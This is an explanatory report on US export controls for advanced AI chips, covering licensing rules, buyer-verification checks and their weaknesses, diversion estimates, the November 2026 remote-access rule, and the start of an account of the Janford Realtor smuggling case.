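# How sellers of AI chips check that buyers and resellers comply with export controls, and where the checks fail

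## AI chip export controls and how the chips are sold

AI chips are processors built to train and run artificial intelligence models in data centres. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, designs the best-known ones, such as the H100. Since October 2022, the United States has required a government licence for exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department responsible for civilian goods with military uses, writes and enforces these controls as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). When BIS widened the controls in October 2023, it said it was closing loopholes and restricting Beijing's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. Morrison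 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives a broader purpose, which is to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power that frontier AI models need, whether military or civilian.

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on where the chips are going and who owns the buyer. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries to which shipments need a licence, with few exceptions for particular buyers. The number was about 40 until November 2026, when BIS added Brazil and four countries in South-East Asia. For deliveries anywhere else, the seller needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) includes Belarus, Iran and North Korea in its list of these countries.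 A supplier can therefore ordinarily ship servers to a German-owned company in Frankfurt without a licence, but needs one to ship the same servers to a Chinese-owned company in the same city.

A licence grants that permission for a specific transaction. The applicant tells BIS what it wants to ship, how many units, to whom and for what use, and BIS decides together with other agencies. BIS also publishes the policies it uses to review applications. Under a "presumption of denial", it refuses unless the applicant gives a strong reason not to. Under "case-by-case review", it starts with no presumption either way. For most sales to the United Arab Emirates, it presumes approval.

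Many of these chips never enter the United States. For example, TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 in Taiwan, and the chip could then go to a server factory and a customer elsewhere in Asia. US jurisdiction covers these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which applies the EAR to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. The controls still apply after the first sale. Sending a chip from one foreign country to another (a reexport) or transferring it to a new party within the same country (an in-country transfer) can also require a licence, and a foreign reseller who doesn't get a required licence breaks US law. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) quotes the official shorthand that "the law follows the goods". To trace chips abroad, US officials may need a foreign company's records, and often the help of its government.

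### The opening for the H200

According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell the H200, and AMD its comparable MI325X, to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided that their total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, said in a BIS statement that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

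Most of the conditions concern supply. The exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their own orders, and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, which confirms what the chip is but not who will end up with it. To control who uses the chips, BIS relies on the Chinese recipient, which must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use, and on the applicant, which must list remote users from China and seven other places. The relaxed policy covers only exports from the United States to users inside China or Macau, and BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere.

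Few H200s reached China at first. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips from Nvidia or intermediaries, but that the firms held back after guidance from Beijing. Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. The first deliveries under Chinese import licences followed in August, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. There is some doubt about how closely BIS examined the applications, because three unnamed people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals (*U.S. Commerce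 Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping any (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). She did not say why shipments had stopped. The $2.4 billion covers all licensed products of the Hopper generation, to which the H200 belongs (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). It is small compared with the $89 billion that Nvidia's data-centre business took in during the quarter to July (Observer, *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings*, 2026).

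Reuters, in a report carried as Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, said about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. That count is hard to reconcile with the quarter's $2.4 billion in sales, which would work out to $4,000 a chip, far below what an H200 costs. Either most of the stock lay outside the quarter's sales or the count is too high. The licensing policy still stands. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* notes that Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell and Rubin chips remain barred from China. Smugglers now have the most reason to move those chips.

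### From the designer to the last buyer

Nvidia sells most of its chips without using appointed dealers that it can monitor. Some large customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy finished servers from companies that build them around Nvidia's chips, and Avellar and Grunewald name Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE. Still others buy from resellers, which are numerous, mostly small and spread around the world. Wholesale distributors, only a few of which are large, supply these resellers and rarely deal with end customers.

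At the end of the chain, a data-centre operator installs the servers. It may run its own models on them or rent the computing power to customers, who use the chips remotely over the internet. The operator may later sell the hardware second-hand.

| Party | Usually passes the chip to | Last sees it, in the normal course |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer (Nvidia, AMD) | Server builders, distributors, some end customers | On delivery to that first buyer |
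| Server builder (Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, HPE, Gigabyte) | Distributors, resellers, end customers | When the finished server ships |
| Distributor (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro, Arrow Electronics) | Resellers | When the order leaves its warehouse |
| Reseller | End customers or other resellers | When its own buyer takes delivery |
| Data-centre operator | Nobody, or a second-hand buyer | For as long as the server stays in its racks |
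| Second-hand trader | Whoever pays | On resale |

Each seller knows its own buyer but, without special effort, little about later buyers. A chip designer such as Nvidia knows how many of its chips exist and has the most to lose from a scandal, but three or four sales can separate it from whoever installs them. The installer's supplier may be a firm the designer has never heard of. Designers sometimes look further down the chain, and Nvidia may send its own staff to the site if an order is large enough, but such visits are unusual.

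The government has a similar gap in its information. BIS can read licence applications and export filings, which give quantities and named end users, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these records total the chips exported over time without showing how many are in a given building today. Sellers also lack a legal incentive to close the gap entirely, because Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what happens after a resale only if they had "knowledge", a term with a broad legal meaning, that the reseller meant to divert the chips.

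Restricted chips are sold fairly openly in China, because Chinese law does not forbid selling them. In 2025, the Financial Times found sellers advertising restricted Nvidia chips on the social media platforms Douyin and Xiaohongshu (republished as *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*). Its reporters saw pictures of packaging with the logos of Super Micro, Dell and Asus. The reporters did not suggest that these companies knew of the sales, and the companies said they complied strictly with export controls and acted against partners who did not.

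### What verification has to establish

Avellar and Grunewald define verification as obtaining information that shows with a high degree of confidence whether someone has violated the controls. They divide it into finding out where the chips are, who holds them, and what the holder uses them for.

A check can confirm one fact about compliance and miss others. If an inspector visits a data centre in Malaysia and finds every server on the list, switched on and with the right serial number, the visit confirms where the servers are that day. It doesn't show whether the operator's ultimate parent is in Shanghai or which customers log in from elsewhere. Similarly, a seller might search company registers before a sale and find a real business with honest owners, but that business can still ship the servers to China a month later. Avellar and Grunewald therefore treat such a search as a screen before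 export, not as a way to monitor anyone afterwards.

Use is probably the hardest of these to check. Avellar and Grunewald rate ten methods and give "high" effectiveness only to those that check location. Methods that check the holder get "medium", and comparing a buyer's declared use with its line of business gets "low". They also argue that a check a determined smuggler could beat can still be worth having if beating it raises the smuggler's costs. That is reasonable, but a check's value then depends on how much smugglers stand to earn and how many chips are already getting through.

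### How many chips have gone astray

*Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of diversion, the movement of lawfully sold chips to places or users without a licence. It was published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the supply of computing power for AI. Epoch AI estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. The median is 660,000, roughly a third of all the AI computing power in the country. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, so a newer B200 counts as more than one. In actual chips, the median is about 466,000. The estimate excludes chips abroad that Chinese customers use remotely.

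Epoch AI reasoned that every smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and then find a buyer in China, so it estimated the number at both points. To estimate how many chips left the supply chain, it collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or disappeared. Nearly nine-tenths of that total comes from two cases. One is the US government's prosecution of men linked to Super Micro. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and rests on the gap between the number of Nvidia processors it imported and the number Nvidia later catalogued at its sites. No court has established that all the chips in either case reached China, so Epoch AI discounted the total, then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling.

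That last step widens the range most. Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80 per cent of diversion has been detected, with a median of 25 per cent (one of its footnotes gives 60 as the upper figure). With 300,000 detected H100-equivalents and no other corrections, the true total would be 375,000 at 80 per cent detection and 3 million at 10 per cent. The median relies on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which is reasonable without better evidence, but the rate for chip diversion may differ.

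Epoch AI also made an estimate from the resale side, multiplying the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Both numbers are poorly known, so it allowed for 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, with ordinary yearly sales of about 200 to 12,000 chips per vendor. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate was about 700,000 H100-equivalents from the resale side, compared with about 530,000 from the diversion side.

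Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging simulated values from each, which it acknowledges makes the final range narrower than either estimate's range. The narrower range is justified only to the extent that the errors in the two estimates are independent. Some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence, so the range may need to be wider.

For an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. CNAS (2025) estimated that these implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but warned that the data were patchy and likely unreliable. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives the paper's overall range for chips smuggled during 2024 as 10,000 to several hundred thousand, and Epoch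 AI cites its central figure as 140,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk later extended the CNAS figures to reach a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. The three estimates overlap comfortably, but they are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS number and Epoch AI used the CNAS assumptions about vendors for the resale part of its estimate.

Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that this mismatch is consistent with smuggling. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical "fingerprints" of Blackwell chips in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The fingerprints are stronger evidence that the developers used Blackwells than that the chips were smuggled. A Chinese developer that rented Blackwells in a foreign data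 centre would have left the same fingerprints, and such rentals were generally lawful until BIS changed the rules in November 2026.

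## What the law requires a seller to find out

Before a seller ships AI chips or servers, it has to work out whether the sale needs a licence. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), that depends on what the item is, where it is going, who owns the buyer, whether anyone involved is on a restricted list, and what the buyer will do with the chips. A seller can usually answer the first two questions from its own records. For the rest it relies heavily on what the buyer tells it, so it matters a great deal how far the law lets the seller rely on those answers.

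### Five questions before shipping

The seller first has to find out how the product is classified. Controlled AI chips fall under export classification 3A090, and the servers that contain them fall under 4A090. A chip's classification depends mainly on its TPP and, since 2023, also on its performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that BIS added the density test to stop buyers from getting round the limit with a larger number of smaller chips. The chip's designer works out these figures, so a reseller of H100s rarely has any doubt about them. A controlled chip remains subject to the EAR when it is built into a foreign-made server (National Law Review, 2026).

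The seller must also find out the destination, the country where the chips will end up. A seller that knows a warehouse in Singapore will send the servers on to Shenzhen is exporting to China. Hong Kong counts as part of China for this purpose. The 2023 list of licence destinations given by Mondaq also includes Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. For those three, BIS presumed approval unless the recipient belonged to a company from an embargoed country.

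That exception raises the third question, whether the buyer is a "restricted company", meaning that it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another restricted country. BIS adopted this test in October 2023 to stop Chinese firms from obtaining chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches. The seller therefore has to trace the buyer's ownership to its ultimate parent.

The fourth question is whether any party to the sale appears on a government list. The best known is BIS's Entity List, which names companies that cannot receive specified goods without a licence. Software can match names against the list, but identifying the subsidiaries of listed companies is harder. In September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to affiliates at least half owned by listed companies, then suspended the change until 9 November 2026 (BIS (2025)). BIS has apparently extended the suspension,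 because PRIA's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* lists a later Federal Register document whose title refers to an extension. While the suspension lasts, a subsidiary with a different name can pass the list check even if its parent would fail it.

Finally, the seller has to consider the end use. The EAR require a licence for exports that will support nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, or certain military and intelligence users, even when the destination and buyer would otherwise raise no problem. These controls generally apply when the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden use.

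### What counts as knowledge

Section 772.1 of the EAR defines knowledge more broadly than everyday speech does. A seller has knowledge of a fact if it is positively aware that the fact is true or substantially certain to become true, or if it is aware of a high probability of either. Officials and courts can infer that awareness from evidence that the seller consciously disregarded facts it had or wilfully avoided learning others. A seller can therefore know, in the legal sense, that a buyer will divert chips even though nobody has told it.

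BIS explains how to apply this in its know-your-customer guidance, a supplement to part 732 of the EAR. The seller should look at the information it receives in the normal course of business and watch for red flags, such as a customer who is reluctant to discuss the end use, a product that doesn't fit the customer's line of business, or a freight forwarder named as the final destination. If there are no red flags and no other rule requires more, the seller may rely on the customer's statements and has no general duty to verify them.

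A red flag creates a duty to inquire. The seller can go ahead with the sale if it finds a satisfactory explanation. Otherwise it should hold the shipment or take the matter to BIS. The guidance also forbids "self-blinding", or cutting off information that would ordinarily reach the firm. For example, a manager may not tell sales staff to avoid asking customers about end use. Such an instruction doesn't protect the firm, because it is itself evidence of wilful avoidance.

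Suppose a distributor receives an order from a cloud company in Lisbon for 50 servers with eight H100s each. The company has been in business for six years. It names its Portuguese owners, gives the address of a data centre with enough power for the servers, and signs a statement that it will install them there. The statement is a lie, and two months later the servers are in Shenzhen. The Lisbon company has broken US law by reexporting them without a licence. The distributor usually has not, because nothing it knew pointed to China and the guidance allowed it to accept the answers. ("Usually", because BIS can bring some civil cases without proving knowledge.)

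Suppose the same order comes from a four-month-old company registered at an accountant's address. It won't name the data centre, and it wants the servers left in their boxes at a freight forwarder's warehouse. The distributor's compliance officer wants to ask why, but the sales manager tells her to leave the customer alone. If the servers reach Shenzhen, prosecutors can argue, even without an email that mentions China, that the distributor saw several red flags and deliberately avoided learning the explanation.

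A seller's liability for chips that are diverted to China depends on the information it had. This standard is fairly good at catching complicit sellers but poor at catching buyers who lie well. It also gives honest sellers little incentive to investigate. The ban on self-blinding stops a seller from turning away information it would normally receive, but doesn't require it to hire an investigator. An investigator might also find a red flag that the seller would have to resolve before making the sale. Some reform proposals would change the liability standard for this reason.

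### Warnings for chip sellers and a procedure for foundries

BIS has told sellers what suspicious AI chip orders look like. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) revised the general list of red flags, adding eight according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. In May 2025, BIS issued guidance specifically on the diversion of AI chips.

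The May 2025 guidance focuses on new customers, especially those that began buying advanced chips after the controls started in October 2022. Some are ordinary companies joining the AI boom, but others may have been set up to buy for customers in China who no longer can. BIS advised sellers to check when a new customer was incorporated and whether its parent company is headquartered in a restricted country. Another red flag is a data centre that can't confirm it has the electricity, cooling and floor space to run the chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the guidance pointed exporters towards scrutinising data centres above 10 megawatts.

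Asking about physical capacity is sensible because a front company would find a grid connection harder to fake than a business plan, though it could still give the address of a real data centre that belongs to someone else. The guidance is only advice, and a seller doesn't have to file anything to show that it followed it. It still has indirect legal force, because a seller that ignores a pattern BIS has publicly described as a red flag will find it harder to claim that it noticed nothing unusual.

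Four months earlier, BIS had treated foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, much more strictly. Foundries can be deceived about a customer just as resellers can. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) covers foundries and the companies that package finished chips. A foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip, roughly one made with 16-nanometre or newer technology, is a controlled data-centre chip. Unless the foundry can overcome this presumption, it needs a licence wherever such chips require one.

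There were originally three ways to do that (summarised in a later amendment, BIS 2026): through a BIS-approved chip designer, a BIS-approved packaging company, or an "authorised" designer that meets criteria in the rule. To be approved, a company must apply to BIS, and a committee of officials decides. For certain authorised designers, the foundry has to complete a customer vetting form and report its business with them to BIS.

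A foundry must therefore follow a set procedure to overcome a presumption against the sale, while a distributor of finished H100s may believe its customer unless it sees one of a list of warning signs. The rules probably differ partly because only a handful of foundries can make advanced chips, so BIS can approve their customers one at a time, which it could hardly do for every reseller.

BIS has since changed the foundry rule twice. In April 2026, it pushed back a deadline in the criteria for overcoming the presumption. In November, it removed two of the routes for designers with a location or ultimate parent in certain countries, according to National Law Review. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns of immediate disruption for designers in countries such as Israel, who can no longer qualify as authorised and must already have BIS's approval.

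Sellers of finished chips received no comparable procedure in the meantime. BIS issued guidance on the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies in mid-2026, but critics objected that it listed no checks sellers should use to identify those subsidiaries.

### Licences for five more countries

BIS released a much more demanding rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which allowed the agency to skip the usual notice and public comment before the rule took effect. The public can still comment until 19 January 2027. Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this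 as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" as the reason. BIS will review applications case by case, considering how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with US investigators. By contrast, BIS still presumes approval for most countries that were on the older list, including Vietnam.

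The requirement doesn't apply if the final recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore receive servers in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian-owned competitor next door cannot. In return, the supplier must send BIS a report by the first business day of the following month. National Law Review lists the contents:

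- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product's name, stock number, export classification and TPP
- the quantity and the date

These reports will tell BIS every month who received which chips but, like its other records, they won't show where the chips are later.

Law firms disagree about whether the rule also added the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight list it among the new licence destinations, but BIS's summary in the Federal Register names only the five countries, and the Emirates had been on the list since 2023. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes a separate BIS rule, published in July 2026, that probably explains the disagreement. The July rule gives the Emirates more favourable treatment, and the November rule keeps a licence requirement there to the extent that the July rule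 calls for one. The Emirates are therefore better described as an existing licence destination with special terms than as a new one.

### The limit on renting to Chinese companies

The November rule also restricts sales to data centres based on who their customers are. A seller needs a licence if it has knowledge that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, restricted companies with access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. The licence requirement applies even in countries where the sale would otherwise need no licence, and WilmerHale point out that it also covers foreign data centres run by American companies. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country.

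A data centre crosses the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP when it gives restricted companies access to 758 H100s. The H100's peak speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which is multiplied by 8 to give a TPP of 15,832. Dividing the threshold by that figure gives 757.96. National Law Review made the same calculation for newer products.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
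|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

That is a small quantity by industry standards. The 758 H100s would fit in 95 servers and draw about one megawatt, a tenth of the power draw at which the May 2025 guidance recommended scrutiny. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration published in January 2025 but BIS never enforced, would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence. The November rule formally abolishes that scheme.

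The threshold counts only the computing power that restricted companies can access, so a data centre with far more in total can remain below it. An operator can't stay below it by dividing the work between sites. If two data centres share workloads over a network and each offers 400 H100s to Chinese customers, the limit applies to their combined 12.7 million TPP. The limit also covers indirect access, such as a Singaporean company renting chips to train a model for a Chinese one. Computing power that serves only "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, is exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate text, images or software don't qualify.

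The biggest change for sellers is in the knowledge standard. BIS now expects an exporter to find out how the data centre checks its own customers, including whether restricted parties directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, that is a red flag, and BIS will presume the seller has knowledge unless the seller resolves the problem before shipping. Sellers must also keep records of those checks and tell recipients that a later change to a restricted use needs permission.

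In the Lisbon example, the distributor could no longer rely only on what the cloud company said about itself. It would also have to ask who rents the company's computers and who owns those customers. If the company refused to answer, citing confidentiality, the distributor would have to resolve the red flag or treat the sale as one that needs a licence. A dishonest company could still provide a false customer list, which the distributor would detect only if something in it looked wrong.

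After delivery, a data centre also needs a licence once it starts providing restricted companies with more than the permitted amount, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Operators that were already providing a "significant" amount before the rule have 90 days from its effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS did not define "significant" for this purpose, but A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect the term to include anything above 12,000,000 TPP.

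### Whether BIS could already control rented chips

BIS's authority to regulate rentals is uncertain. It previously advised that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale also notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud computing, apparently because it thought the law had to change first. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill, whose sponsor, Michael Lawler, argued that physical export controls did not cover remote access. The bill has not become law.

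BIS describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls". Restricted companies already needed a licence to obtain the chips, so BIS is now limiting shipments that would give them the same computing power by another route. This argument seems strongest for sellers, because a distributor that sends servers to a data centre is plainly exporting goods, and the EAR have long regulated exports by end use.

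The argument is weaker for an operator that already has the servers and accepts a new customer, because the hardware neither moves nor changes owner. BIS addresses this by treating a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer. If a court rejected that reading, BIS could still control new shipments, but perhaps not chips already installed. WilmerHale adds that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition an existing data centre would break by continuing without a licence.

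The October 2023 rule required a licence for chips destined "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. BIS now makes the more contentious claim that "for" always covered chips sent to somebody else on such a company's behalf. BIS says this includes chips for a data centre where a restricted company is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50 per cent of the total computing power. If BIS is right, some of the overseas rentals that Chinese developers widely regarded as lawful have needed a licence since 2023.

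The older control and the new one can cover different arrangements. If a Chinese company rents 600 of the 1,000 H100s in a data centre, it is the primary user under the older control, but its 9.5 million TPP is below the new threshold. If it rents 1,000 of 10,000, its 15.8 million TPP exceeds the new threshold, but it is far from being the primary user.

The Tom's Hardware article *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia told data-centre operators earlier in November that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. An operator with 10,000 H100s could follow that instruction and still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, more than six times the new threshold.

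BIS's reading of the 2023 rule has some basis in the text. "For an entity" is naturally wider than "to an entity", and it would be odd if a Chinese company could avoid the control by having a friendly firm take delivery on its behalf. Extending the phrase to a rental customer is a bigger step. The National Law Review calls the claim retroactive and notes that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing services. BIS's own earlier advice had pointed against this reading, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable". A company that relied on that advice could reasonably argue that it lacked fair warning.

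BIS has nevertheless said that companies in violation of the older requirement "should submit a voluntary self disclosure". A seller that supplied a data centre used mainly by one Chinese customer could earn leniency by disclosing the sale, but disclosure would come close to accepting BIS's interpretation, which the seller might be able to defeat in court. If the seller stays silent and BIS's interpretation prevails, it will have lost the chance of leniency for disclosing.

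## Checking the buyer before the sale

In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a seller tries to find out who a buyer is, who owns it and what it wants the goods for. The check matters most for sales that need no licence, because the government doesn't review them beforehand. Until November 2026, sales to data centres in Singapore needed no licence, according to Headtopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO as Open-Weight AI and Chip Export Rules*, so the seller's own check was the main obstacle to a dishonest buyer there.

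Avellar and Grunewald write that exporters currently check buyers mostly by collecting documents and information to confirm that a buyer isn't a shell or front for a restricted end user. BIS doesn't prescribe a fixed procedure for finished chips, and sellers differ in how thoroughly they check. A careful seller roughly follows the steps below.

### Steps in a KYC check

The seller asks for the certificate of incorporation, the names of directors and shareholders, recent accounts and the address where the servers will run. It compares these with the public company register and looks up the addresses or sends someone to visit them. This catches invented companies, dissolved companies and offices that are only mailboxes, but not a properly registered front company. In many countries, registering a company takes a few days and costs a few hundred dollars, and all the papers are genuine. A smuggler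 can also buy a dormant company that is several years old, which gets around BIS's advice to check when a new customer was incorporated.

**Restricted lists.** The seller uses software to compare the names of the company, its directors and its owners with the Entity List and other government lists. The software has to accept approximate matches because Chinese names can be spelled several ways in Latin letters and many people use more than one name. As a result, it also flags strangers with similar names, and an employee has to clear each of them by hand. List screening reliably stops a listed company that orders under its own name. It misses newly formed companies and those that officials are investigating but have not yet listed.

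**Owners.** The seller next traces the buyer's ownership through each layer of shareholders to its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The EAR's headquarters test, as written, depends only on the ultimate parent company, so a Singaporean company doesn't become restricted merely because its owner is a Chinese citizen who lives in Singapore. Sellers still have good reason to identify the beneficial owners, since a buyer that hides its owner may also be hiding a parent company.

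Buyers who want to evade this step usually use nominees, who hold shares or directorships in name only and act on someone else's instructions. Nominees are legal in many financial centres, and a company register that lists them can be accurate without naming the person in charge. Many governments require companies to report who controls them, but sellers often can't see these reports. Singapore keeps its register of controllers closed to the public, and in 2022 the European Union's highest court struck down the rule that had opened such registers to everyone. The seller then has to rely on the buyer to name its owners, and a dishonest buyer will lie about them.

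Avellar and Grunewald propose "enhanced" checks for defined high-risk sales, in which exporters use specialised platforms to search corporate filings and other public records for links to companies of concern. These searches can identify a director who also sits on the board of a listed company's subsidiary, or trace a chain of holding companies too long for an employee to follow by hand. They miss links that nobody has recorded, such as a private agreement between a nominee and the real owner.

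The buyer signs an **end-use declaration** that names the end user, the site and the purpose, and promises not to pass the servers on without permission. This may stop an honest buyer who didn't know the rules, but a smuggler will sign it anyway. The declaration is more useful after the chips have gone missing, because a false statement can be an offence even in a country that doesn't enforce American export law, such as Singapore. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) quotes Singapore's government as saying that it doesn't enforce other countries' "unilateral export controls" but does act against fraud and dishonesty. The Singaporean police can therefore have a case under local law against a buyer who lies to a server supplier.

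**Line of business.** Finally, the seller compares the order with the buyer's business. A dental practice, for example, has no use for 400 AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald also mention orders that exceed the buyer's stated needs and configurations that wouldn't suit the declared location. This check is hard to rely on because the AI boom has drawn in companies from unrelated businesses. CoreWeave, now a large American supplier of rented AI computing, started out mining cryptocurrency. A front can also register as an AI cloud company from the start, so that its declared business matches the order.

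Almost every step in checking a buyer depends on information that the buyer supplies or has filed itself. The most useful evidence comes from third parties that would lose something by lying for the buyer, such as its bank, its landlord or the electricity company that serves its data centre. Sellers have to ask for that evidence separately, and an honest customer may resent the delay.

### How many fronts would get through

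Suppose a seller has 1,000 buyers, 20 of which are fronts, and a fairly good check flags 70 per cent of the fronts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other buyers. The check would flag 14 fronts, miss 6 and wrongly flag 49 other buyers. These figures are invented because nobody has published the real ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fronts | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Honest buyers | 49 | 931 | 980 |
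| All buyers | 63 | 937 | 1,000 |

Only 14 of the 63 buyers that the check flags are fronts. A compliance officer who investigates all 63 will find an innocent explanation in more than three cases out of four, and may come to expect one. The sales staff will remember the 49 good customers she delayed. Six fronts still pass the check and get their chips, but the check is worth making because it reduces the share of fronts among accepted buyers from 2 per cent to about 0.6 per cent.

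If a stricter check caught 90 per cent of the fronts and wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the honest buyers, only two fronts would pass, but false alarms would rise from 49 to 147. The seller would have to investigate 98 more honest buyers to catch four more fronts. It would pay for all of that work, while the US government would get most of the benefit.

A smuggler whose company is rejected can also try again with another. If each attempt independently has a 30 per cent chance of passing, a smuggler with three companies has a 66 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.7³), and a smuggler with five has an 83 per cent chance. Real attempts aren't independent. The chance of success rises as the smuggler learns which answers caused trouble, but falls if a seller recognises a director or an address from an earlier application. The smuggler can also take the same company to a different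 seller, because a seller that refuses a customer generally has no duty to warn its competitors.

The example counts buyers rather than chips, so it leaves out the size of each order. A single front company that orders thousands of servers could account for a large part of a year's smuggling, far more than six fronts that order ten servers each.

### Janford Realtor

In November 2025, US authorities arrested four men and accused them of sending Nvidia chips to China through Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida. The Justice Department (2025) named them as Hon Ning Ho, Cham Li, Jing Chen and Brian Raymond, and alleged that the scheme involved false paperwork and fake contracts. The details below are the prosecutors' account, taken from the charges.

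Ho and Li owned and controlled Janford. According to Fortune (2025), the indictment alleges that Ho, Li and Chen found customers in China who wanted Nvidia chips, then placed orders through Janford and another American company. The Justice Department says the conspiracy ran from September 2023 to November 2025 and sent chips through Malaysia and Thailand. It also says that Janford, despite its name, never took part in any property deals.

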